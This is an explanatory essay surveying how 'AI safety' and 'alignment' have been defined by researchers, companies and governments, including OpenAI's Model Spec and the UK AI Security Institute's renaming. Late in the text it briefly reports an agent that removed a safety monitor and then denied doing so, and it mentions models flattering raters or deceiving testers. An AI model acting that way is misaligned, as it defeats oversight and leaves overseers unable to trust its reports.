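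Tech Policy Press describes safety as a "boundary object", something that groups can work on together while understanding it differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits that description well. It is also the best candidate for an exemplar in Gallie's sense, though its admirers see it as continuing different traditions.

The name became common outside research much later. In *AI safety*, Nerlich (2024) searched the news database Nexis and found that English-language coverage surged shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. She thought that by then there were many specific "AI safeties", in fields such as medicine, finance and transport, and that the overall definition seemed to be "breaking down".

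### Two starting points

Engineers agreed on a meaning for "safe" long before chatbots existed. As Fearnley and Habli describe it, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can seldom reduce risk to zero, so they must decide how much is acceptable for a particular use. A lift can be safe in this sense even if it has a tiny chance of killing someone. International standards for electronic safety equipment and cars use this definition.

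The other starting point is the fear that a future system will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think people have defined the field by catastrophic risk for as long as the phrase "AI safety" has existed.

Which research counts as a later addition to AI safety depends on how the field began. If it began as a branch of engineering, research on superintelligence was added later. If it began with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, superintelligence was the original subject, and much of the everyday engineering was added later, such as making an image classifier work on blurred photographs. Research on discrimination is a later addition in either case.

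This helps explain why published histories disagree about the direction of the change. Fearnley and Habli think the meaning of "safety" widened from engineering to include existential risk, among other things. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* describes a field that began with AGI and widened to cover more ordinary harms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think discussion has recently narrowed to existential risk, perhaps overshadowing decades of work on reliable systems. Fearnley and Habli quote this complaint to support their own claim that the meaning widened.

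These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A term can widen to cover a new subject, and people can then discuss that subject so much that they neglect the old ones. The accounts also trace different histories. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* follows people who discussed AGI, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh follow a kind of technical work, including some that its authors may never have called AI safety.

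### Fearnley and Habli's case for concept creep

Fearnley and Habli give three reasons for measuring changes in the meaning of "AI safety" against the engineering definition. Many writers regard AI safety as an extension of safety engineering and use its methods. The definition is built into standards that companies already follow. It is clear enough that we can tell when someone has gone beyond it.

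Fearnley and Habli find two main kinds of horizontal creep. One extends "AI safety" to systemic injustice, such as discrimination and damage to democratic institutions. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for an "expansive" definition of AI safety and listed both discriminatory hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes as accidental harms. Fearnley and Habli accept that safety engineers were not indifferent to injustice, but say they treated it as secondary.

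The other kind is the inclusion of existential risk. Fearnley and Habli quote the researcher Richard Ngo, who feared that humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. They argue that this goes beyond physical harm, because it also concerns people's freedom to decide what to do with their lives.

Fearnley and Habli's example of vertical creep is emotional wellbeing. Safety engineers already counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as a harm, and they studied how a cluttered cockpit display can overload a pilot's attention. Researchers now also study whether chatbots make their users anxious, lonely or dependent, and some want mental health to be part of the standard safety tests for language models. Fearnley and Habli attribute this partly to concern for vulnerable people. A conversation that would barely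 trouble most users may harm someone with depression, and a chatbot can adapt what it says to each user.

They think this creep has had good and bad effects. One benefit is that people who assess a system will look for more kinds of harm and may notice how one leads to another. Another is that safety cases will have to be more specific. In a safety case, which the British nuclear industry began using more than sixty years ago, a developer argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" could refer to many harms, developers will have to say which ones they mean, how they have reduced them and for whom.

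The main problem they describe is conflict within the field. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Reed Albergotti made a similar complaint in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), asking readers to imagine that the American workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs. Some researchers object instead to including existential risk, because they don't want to be associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, or with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

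Fearnley and Habli add that a very broad term can hide trade-offs between safety and other valuable properties. It can also make safetywashing easier, because a company can present a general improvement in its model as an advance in safety. They do not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Their argument about safety cases could also support either side, because a developer may respond to a vague word by defining it carefully or by taking advantage of the vagueness. They don't show which has happened more often.

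### Is engineering the right baseline?

To show that a word's meaning has crept, we would ideally compare how the same people used it at different times. Fearnley and Habli mostly compare safety engineers' definition with what AI researchers, governments and campaigners have said recently. They acknowledge in a footnote that some of the difference is between safety in general and AI safety in particular. Yudkowsky's part of the field was concerned with existential risk from the start, rather than adding it to the engineers' definition later, so Fearnley and Habli are measuring a difference between two communities.

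It's also odd to treat extinction as a new kind of harm, because the engineering definition already counts deaths as harm. An engineer is more likely to object that nobody knows how to estimate the probability of extinction. Fearnley and Habli have a stronger case with the loss of human control over the future, which could happen without any deaths and has no obvious place in the engineering definition.

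Another difficulty is that they think new technology is the main cause of the creep. A lift could not make its passengers lonely, so engineers had no reason to ask whether it did. If a chatbot can, a researcher who calls it unsafe may be applying the old idea of unacceptable harm to a new machine. The word would then have new applications without much change in meaning. But this objection applies only to harms that engineers would have counted if they had come across them. Ordinary machines could already cause mild distress, and engineers usually did not count it, so the objection weakens the argument for vertical creep less.

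If "safety" first meant the survival of humanity, extending it to an individual's emotional wellbeing looks like an even larger change. Including discrimination counts as horizontal creep from either starting point, which makes it Fearnley and Habli's most secure example.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a project should count as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. They think many researchers would agree with it if asked, but would still treat the field as narrower. One of their examples is Wikipedia's article, which defined AI safety by harm in general and then described the field as particularly concerned with existential risk.

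Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their proposal with two narrower ones. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. They judge all three by whether they explain what typical safety projects have in common and whether adopting them would help reduce harm.

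They think both narrower conceptions leave out work that clearly belongs. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing systems and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model may produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: its training text contained both. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would seek power, even though such arguments helped start the field.

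They argue that a field will prevent more harm by ranking projects on their merits than by ruling some out in advance. They also worry about gatekeeping. Two papers could report nearly the same experiments, but under the Catastrophic Conception only a paper that connected its results with future systems would count as AI safety. The researchers most likely to make that connection are those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception.

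The Safety Conception is broad, but it excludes some research on the ethics of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out work on whether an institution can legitimately use AI to govern people, on justice for people a system has already harmed, and on new forms of political representation that AI might make possible. These projects may be worthwhile, but reducing harm is not their main aim.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in such a broad field, research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents the most harm. They suspect that it doesn't have more merit than other work, and a reader who thinks it does has good reason to be nervous about the proposal.

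Their reply depends on whether people can compare the merits of very different projects, which may be too much to expect. A company can measure discrimination in its hiring this year, but nobody can measure a small reduction in the chance of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that technical work on existing systems is easier to do and assess. A committee comparing the two kinds of project might favour the measurable one even if the other mattered more.

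The argument also comes close to assuming its conclusion. If the test of a definition is whether it helps reduce every kind of harm from AI, one that mentions every kind has a large advantage. By similar reasoning, cancer research should not be a separate field, because doctors would do more good by ranking all medical projects together, but specialists can be useful even when their subject isn't the whole problem.

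Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that cancer researchers don't claim the word "medicine" for themselves. As a compromise, people who study extinction could use a narrower name. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "existential safety" and openly sets many other safety problems aside, without arguing that they matter less. Others have preferred "alignment", which has its own complications. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their arguments apply to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. A new name won't settle that disagreement, because it is about how to organise research.

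### Who counts as a safety researcher?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also want a broad field, and they support their case with a review of published research. They searched two databases for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed citations from 11 influential papers. This gave them 2,783 papers. They removed those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

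The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that can make a system fail. Other large groups dealt with systems that people cannot monitor properly and designs that wrongly specify a system's purpose. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers that directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. They fear that defining it by existential risk will exclude researchers, mislead the public and make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that lawmakers may be wary of anything that sounds like science fiction.

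The review shows that a substantial literature on making AI systems safe has little to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence of what "AI safety" means, because the search for "robust" would find many papers whose authors did not use that name. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the online forums where people concerned about existential risk do much of their work, and that they included only some influential preprints. Their search ended in November 2023.

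Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the people that review was most likely to miss. They describe a community that grew from the early 2000s around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk. They examined its online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Someone might join a student group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company and spend evenings reading safety papers on a forum. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this is how the community passes on its moral convictions along with its research methods.

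Ahmed and colleagues say that safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". This fairly describes the movement they studied, but they chose it for its interest in such ideas and deliberately left out parallel communities. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from technical papers instead, and found engineers. Because each study's starting point shaped whom it found, neither can establish which group has the better claim to the name.

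Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, objected to how companies were using the term. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in Science, they noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that a purely technical agenda was inadequate and that researchers needed a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions that use it. They included protecting human rights, social justice and democracy in making AI safe. Their view of safety is broader than that of Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who exclude many questions about power and legitimacy.

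Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the communities are. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them with lists of safety and ethics keywords. Only 609 papers used terms from both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category. But about half of these authors had a mixed record, so researchers may move between the categories more easily than that figure suggests. By sorting papers this way, Roytburg and Miller also assume that safety and ethics are different subjects, which is part of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny.

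### One project under each definition

Suppose a company trains software on its past hiring decisions to rank job applications. Those decisions favoured men, so the software learns to rank women below equally qualified men. A researcher develops a test that detects the bias and a retraining method that removes it.

This project is not safety research under the engineering definition that Fearnley and Habli use, because losing a job opportunity is not an injury, damage to property or pollution. They list biased hiring as an example of horizontal creep. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Engineering Conception depends on methods, so the project could count as safety engineering because the researcher identified a hazard, measured it and reduced it.

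The Catastrophic Conception excludes the project as it stands. Without changing any experiments, the researcher might get it included by arguing that the same test could reveal hidden preferences in much more powerful systems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives a less certain answer. The bias is unintended, harmful and a result of poor design, so it fits the paper's definition of an accident, but Amodei and his colleagues listed fairness among related problems that they did not take up. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* includes unintended bias more clearly, giving the example of a medical system that is secure against intruders but unsafe because it is biased. If the company had deliberately trained its software to reject women, the harm would fall outside that definition of safety because it was intended. It would not clearly be a security problem either, since nobody had attacked the software.

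The project clearly counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception, because it aims to reduce harm from an AI system. A second project, to help rejected applicants get compensation, probably would not count unless it aimed to deter companies from using biased software. Lazar and Nelson's approach would include both, along with research on why the company wanted to automate its hiring and who had the power to object.

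Ahmed and colleagues describe a community and give no test for classifying projects, but they would probably place this researcher among the people who call their subject AI ethics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would count her work as safety research, since they include embedded bias among the field's concerns. Their review might still have left out her paper. The database search would have missed it if she wrote about "fairness" and used no word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. Even if the search had found it, they might have rejected it for being only about hiring.

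## "Alignment" and its several senses

Some people who found "AI safety" too broad or too tame have preferred to say they work on alignment. The word sounds more precise, but people have used it in at least four senses. "Aligned" can describe an AI system that serves human values, tries to do what its operator wants, gives answers that people rate as helpful and inoffensive, or follows its developer's published rules.

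The same answer can be aligned in one of these senses and not in another. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. A model could simply write the plan, or it could first ask the user to think about the ethics of selling tobacco.

### Human values

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called for AI that is "provably aligned" with human values in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A few months later, an interviewer for Quanta Magazine asked him what the phrase meant (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015). Russell thought his colleagues had worked on how well machines pursue a goal but had taken the goal itself for granted. A machine like Bostrom's paperclip maker can pursue its goal brilliantly and still make stupid decisions. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he wrote that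 trouble would most likely come from "a failure of value alignment" rather than from a machine spontaneously turning evil.

In slides for a January 2017 conference, Russell (2017) reduced his approach to three ideas. A robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible. The robot is uncertain at first what those values are. Its best source of information about them is what people do. For example, a household robot that watched its owner make coffee every morning would learn that coffee is worth something to people in some circumstances, but it would not come to want coffee for itself.

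Russell did not propose to give machines a list of good values. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes him as saying that no alignment researcher he knows believes in putting "a single universal set" of values into a machine. Other people use "value alignment" to mean that a machine has the right values of its own. David Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, defines the term as acting in accordance with "my values", and suggests testing for it by asking whether you would be comfortable handing the system "the keys to the kingdom".

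It is hard to say which answer about tobacco passes. A machine trained on human behaviour would learn that most people do not want to die of lung cancer, that many smoke anyway, and that few enjoy being lectured. We would have to decide how much the interests of future smokers count against those of the user, which we cannot learn by watching people make coffee.

### What the operator wants

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrower meaning, under which an AI is aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant goes out to buy you apples because it thinks you like them, but you prefer oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned, because it was trying to get you what you wanted.

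Christiano was redefining a term he had already used in another sense, though people sometimes treat this essay as the term's origin. He explains in a postscript that he used to call his subject "the AI control problem", following Nick Bostrom. He had reserved "the alignment problem" for the task of building AI that shares human preferences or values, which is closer to Russell's sense. He switched because some people disliked "control", and later recalled making the change in 2017, during an email discussion with people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The new name covered slightly less, since locking a dangerous AI in a secure box is a way to control it but not to align it.

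Other definitions remained in use alongside the narrow one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018) defined the alignment problem as creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The assistant with the apples is not aligned under this definition, because it did not behave as you intended. Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (December 2018) found no single accepted definition in the literature. Christiano also used the word in more than one sense. His undated note about research funding, *AI alignment topics*, defines alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests", which an AI with good motives and poor judgement might not do. By the time he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2021), he was calling his narrower sense "intent alignment".

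Under that definition, the model should presumably write the tobacco plan, since the user asked for it. A model that gets the tax rules wrong is still aligned if it tried hard to help, but not if it made the mistake on purpose because it disapproves of tobacco. The two plans could be identical, so nobody can apply the definition by reading a single answer. A tester would have to vary the situation, for instance by giving the model a chance to notice and correct its mistake, and would still be inferring a motive.

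Christiano admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise" and that it was unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system. We can't assume that a system wants whatever its training rewarded. He pointed out that natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but that it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to have as many as possible.

One commenter on the essay had a different worry, that merely using "alignment" in Christiano's sense meant agreeing with his priorities. Christiano thought that motives were the urgent part of the problem. The commenter thought it was just as urgent to help people understand their own values and to protect those values from manipulation by other AIs, but Christiano's definition moved this work out of "alignment" and into "competence". Christiano said he had no strong view about which problem should be called "alignment",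 only that his problem needed a name. But if funders and students are looking for alignment research, the problem that gets the name has an advantage.

### What raters prefer

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do many things but did not follow instructions. If you gave it a list of fruit names in English, each with its French translation, and ended with "apple", it would probably supply "pomme". If you just asked for a translation, it might do something else, because it had only learned to continue text. According to Krueger, alignment techniques turned such models into products that anyone could use, and a problem that most AI researchers had dismissed became central to their field almost overnight. Researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want.

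One common technique is to show people several answers, ask which is best, and train the model to produce more answers of that kind. This makes "alignment" easy to test, because a developer can count how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. The result depends on who the raters are and what they think the question means. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 2022 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who were training a model to be helpful and harmless. The researchers did not define either word and mostly let their paid raters interpret them "as they see fit".

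Raters looking for the most helpful answer would probably choose the tobacco plan. If they were looking for the most harmless one, they might choose the ethical questions. They wouldn't learn in either case whether the model was trying to help anybody. People also like flattery, so a model can earn high ratings by telling them what they want to hear.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains that this work addresses the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for" rather than the threat of human extinction. That seems to describe the incentive fairly, but a model that reliably does what its users ask is also useful to people who worry about extinction. The complaint is stronger against anyone who cites good ratings as evidence about the motives of a much more capable system.

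### What the developer's rules require

Since 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. Under these rules, the model should write the tobacco plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first makes the user justify the business. Some rules are fixed, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Others are defaults that a user can change. For example, the model should not normally be abusive, but it should generally comply when a user asks for a comic insult.

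OpenAI tests its models against the Spec with a set of scenarios that covers as many of the rules as possible. It found that compliance had risen over time and took this as evidence of "genuine and broad improvements in model alignment", while allowing for a small effect from judging older models by newer rules. Compliance with a spec is the easiest of the four senses of alignment to test. It is also the only one in which a developer can make a model more aligned without changing the model, by changing the Spec instead. OpenAI says it will adjust either the behaviour or the Spec when training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec.

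In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity was the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It worried that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding morality for everyone. This worry is reasonable, but publishing rules does not remove it, because OpenAI still had to decide that its models should help a tobacco company without moralizing and should not help a bomb-maker.

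OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need "good judgment" in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company described the revision as part of its work on "value alignment", meaning that models should apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining faithful to human intent. OpenAI's rulebook now combines Russell's phrase with something like Christiano's definition, which serves as the foundation.

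The revised Spec includes guidance for cases where these ideas diverge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. By the same reasoning, it could warn a tobacco entrepreneur about an overlooked legal risk but shouldn't conclude that the entrepreneur would really rather sell something else.

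Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the new version is much like the old one in practice. He regrets that OpenAI cut back guidance telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and that it described the cuts as retiring "style guidance". Anyone who thinks alignment is about values would find it odd to call love of humanity a matter of style.

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow its rewritten AI rulebook. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that a week earlier the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The agent broke the rules and surely went against the operator's intentions, but a rater who saw only the denial might have approved of it.

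Other developers have similar documents. Microsoft published one in September 2026, and Anthropic has what it calls a constitution for its model, Claude. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), says OpenAI's revision echoes Anthropic's approach of guiding a model with written principles. Mowshowitz thinks the two companies are diverging, since OpenAI's principles are rules for action and Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. Both may be right, because the companies can both use written principles that differ in content.

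The difference can affect whether a particular answer counts as aligned. An early Anthropic constitution from 2022, which Kirk and colleagues quote, included an instruction to find ways in which the model's last response was "harmful, unethical, or socially biased", without defining those words. A model that followed this instruction might well object to its own tobacco plan, which would align it with Anthropic's 2022 rules but violate OpenAI's 2026 rules.

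### How "alignment" and "safety" changed places

Krueger has worked on extinction risk for years and was a founding research director of the British government's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, partly to make their subject respectable by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. At about the same time, some of them began using "alignment" for the specific problem of stopping a superintelligent system from pursuing the wrong goals and killing everyone. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, he wrote that "AI alignment" had become the more popular term and was "more specific" to extinction risk than "AI safety".

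Then language models made alignment an everyday engineering problem. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

The thesis is good evidence of how one specialist used the words in 2021, but the rest of the account depends on his memory and one conversation. Other evidence suggests the change was slow and uneven. In July 2023, well after GPT-3, *What is 'AI alignment'?* (Snoswell, 2023) still used the words in the older way. It listed bias, misuse and labour exploitation as concrete safety issues and called alignment a "speculative lens" that distracted Silicon Valley from them. Krueger also says "alignment" was invented for the problem of extinction, but Russell's early writing does not quite fit this. Russell mentioned risks to the species, but he thought household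 robots and self-driving cars gave a more immediate reason to work on value alignment.

The exchange is also incomplete, since Krueger says that "AI safety" now usually means preventing extinction but still covers much else. The embarrassment seems to have moved from one name to the other. The researcher who disowned "that crazy safety stuff" was choosing which colleagues to be associated with, and could have done so without changing any experiments.

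The Effective Altruism Forum post that rejected "prevent all harms from AI" as a goal was written by someone who would rather be known for working on alignment than on safety. Following Yudkowsky, the author calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people.

This is a very low standard, and the author defends it by arguing that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting a powerful system to meet it. A circuit that gives the right answer 51 per cent of the time can probably be made much more reliable without much difficulty. But an engineer can run such a circuit a thousand times and take the majority answer, and nobody can do that with an AGI that might kill a billion people on the first run.

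The author did not expect "alignment" to keep its meaning either, writing that the term was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that a replacement might soon be necessary. If Krueger is right about what happened after GPT-3, this was a good prediction.

Krueger believes the confusion does harm. When a company calls a model aligned, it may mean only that the model seems aligned to the company's own researchers, who can't prove it. People say "aligned" as if it were a yes-or-no property, though every existing model sometimes misbehaves and nobody knows how much misbehaviour would be tolerable in a more powerful one. Methods that work now may fail on systems clever enough to deceive their testers. An AI could also be perfectly aligned with a company that cares about profit, or with someone planning a coup. Krueger says these confusions make the situation seem better than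 it is.

That is true of his examples, but the word can also mislead in the other direction. If a researcher calls a chatbot "misaligned" for being rude, a reader who associates the word with extinction may be more alarmed than the rudeness warrants.

### Is "alignment" an empty signifier?

Kirk and colleagues think vagueness may explain the word's success. They borrow the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for words that have no fixed content and can therefore unite people who want different things. People who want higher taxes and people who want lower ones can march together for "change." Similarly, hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values if nobody specifies which values or whose. Laclau thought such words also serve power, because whichever group supplies the content can present its own aims as everybody's.

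Kirk and colleagues argue that the meaning of "alignment" can't stay vague once someone trains a model, because somebody has to decide what the training data will measure. Researchers can ask raters which answer is better overall, or ask about a named quality such as honesty. They can also define the quality in detail or leave the definition to the raters. Google researchers took their definition of safety from the company's own AI principles, while visitors to one public website simply chose the better of two answers. Kirk and colleagues want researchers to report which method they used, because readers may otherwise mistake the opinions of a few American raters for the values of humanity. They don't say that either method is best.

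They concede that people disagree less about extreme cases. Most raters would know without instructions that a model should not try to kill anyone. The choice of raters, or of rules, matters in cases like the tobacco plan.

Their evidence that the word is empty includes a footnote of rival definitions, in which researchers align AI with our standards, wants, motives, expectations, goals or idealised preferences. These definitions show that the word has many meanings, not that it has none. Christiano's definition is imprecise, but it clearly includes the assistant who bought apples and excludes the AI in a locked box. The best example of an empty use is an evaluation in which researchers asked people how far a text was aligned with human values without defining either term.

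Nobody seems to have replied to Kirk and colleagues directly, but Russell and Christiano have each made points that partly answer them. Russell denies that anyone plans to install one universal set of values. That answers the charge of imposing such a set, but a machine that learns from behaviour still has to learn from particular people's behaviour. Christiano expected his loose definition to correspond to a more precise concept, which might become clear only after researchers had made progress. Scientists often begin with a vague word and define it more precisely later, but this works less well when companies already use the word to describe their products.

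Much of the disagreement is what Gallie would have called confusion. If one researcher calls the tobacco plan aligned because the user wanted it, and another because OpenAI's rules permit it, they mean different things by the word and can resolve the dispute by adding an adjective, as Christiano did with "intent alignment". An adjective won't resolve a disagreement about whether the model owes anything to the people who will smoke the cigarettes.

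## How governments have defined and renamed AI safety

A government that founds an institute or drafts a law has to decide what "AI safety" covers, while researchers can leave its meaning open. In November 2023, the British government hosted representatives of 28 countries and the European Union at an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Within three years, Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had founded around the time of the summit, and the American government had also officially stopped using the phrase "artificial intelligence".

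### What the Bletchley summit counted as safety

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government told participants before the summit that AI safety had no agreed definition, and proposed to treat it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". This included accidental and intended harms, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether they affected one person or the whole world. Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended much the same definition.

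The agenda was much narrower. It covered two kinds of risk from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones: misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. Officials wrote that they did not want to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with these problems.

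The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also mentions human rights, fairness, privacy and the United Nations' development goals. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), John Tasioulas remarked that the countries had stretched "safety" to nearly all values. He hoped they had recognised that the focus on existential risk was too restrictive, so his remark may not have been a complaint. On the same page, Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought instead that the summit had defined safety "narrowly around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity, and terrorism", and had therefore ignored a decade of research on the harm AI was already doing.

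Mittelstadt describes the agenda fairly well. Tasioulas is right that the Declaration names many values, but the countries mostly did not call them safety. They listed "safety" alongside human rights, fairness and bias mitigation, and mentioned the development goals as something AI might help achieve. By "particular safety risks", they meant misuse and loss of control of frontier AI. The first paragraph is less clear, because there the countries seem to treat being "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" as part of being safe.

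Tasioulas also suggested that the organisers wanted a politically neutral word. Writing with colleagues in The Conversation, he called safety a "banner" under which industry, government and civil society could meet. This would explain why the organisers chose a broad definition, which almost anyone could accept, and a narrow agenda, which gave the people who cared most about frontier models the meeting they wanted.

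The Ada Lovelace Institute had also asked for a broad agenda. It argued that governments did not have to choose between risks, because testing models before release and holding developers accountable would help with many of them. These measures do help with many risks, but testers still have to decide what to test for, and a small institute that spends a month on bias can't use that month to test for biological weapons risks.

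### Three summits without the word

The countries at Bletchley promised to keep cooperating through "future international AI Safety Summits". None of the next three summits had that name. South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

The Seoul meeting dropped "safety" from its name, but its content changed less. The leaders' declaration called for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, which made safety one of three aims, but sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable.

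The change was larger at the Paris summit, where fifty-seven states and international bodies signed a declaration about sustainability, human rights, inclusion and the future of work. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric, which he described as "focused on existential threats". In 2023 he had thought the Bletchley countries used "safety" for nearly everything. Both descriptions have some basis, since the publicity for Bletchley was much more alarming than its declaration.

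Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris declaration. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He associated "safety" with excessive regulation. Some delegates were also abandoning the word, but because they thought it left out social justice.

The Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific review, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that did keep "safety" in its name. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in its first full edition in January 2025, just before the Paris meeting.

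### Britain's Security Institute

On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he changed the name to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also announced a team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

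Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, added that it had focused on security from the start.

We can compare these statements with the institute's original plan. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) put both safety and security in scope and proposed four areas of testing:

- whether models could help people who wanted to do harm
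- how well the safeguards on models worked
- whether models might escape human control, for example by deceiving their operators or copying themselves
- how models affected society, including through biased outputs, privacy harms, psychological effects and systemic discrimination

The institute kept the first three areas after the change of name. Bias had been part of the fourth, so the remit narrowed, despite what Kyle said about the work. But Hogarth may have been right about what the staff mostly did. The 2023 plan lists what the institute intended to test, which is poor evidence of how it later divided its time. Kyle's mention of freedom of speech is odder because the plan didn't include that subject. He may have been thinking of American complaints that AI safety was a form of censorship, although he didn't say so.

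Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Citing Bengio's report, he also warned that risks could come "from the models themselves" and not only from malicious users. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* proposes that safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns attacks. By that distinction, the Security Institute kept an important part of safety. In July 2025 it also launched a fund for alignment research.

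Critics were more worried about whom the institute would work with. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told UKAuthority that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". AI Now, an American research institute, took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. The press release presents that partnership as part of the new arrangements, but Kyle's letter describes an existing collaboration that would continue. In 2023 the government had already argued that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. The critics were right about the direction, but the institute had been moving that way before it was renamed.

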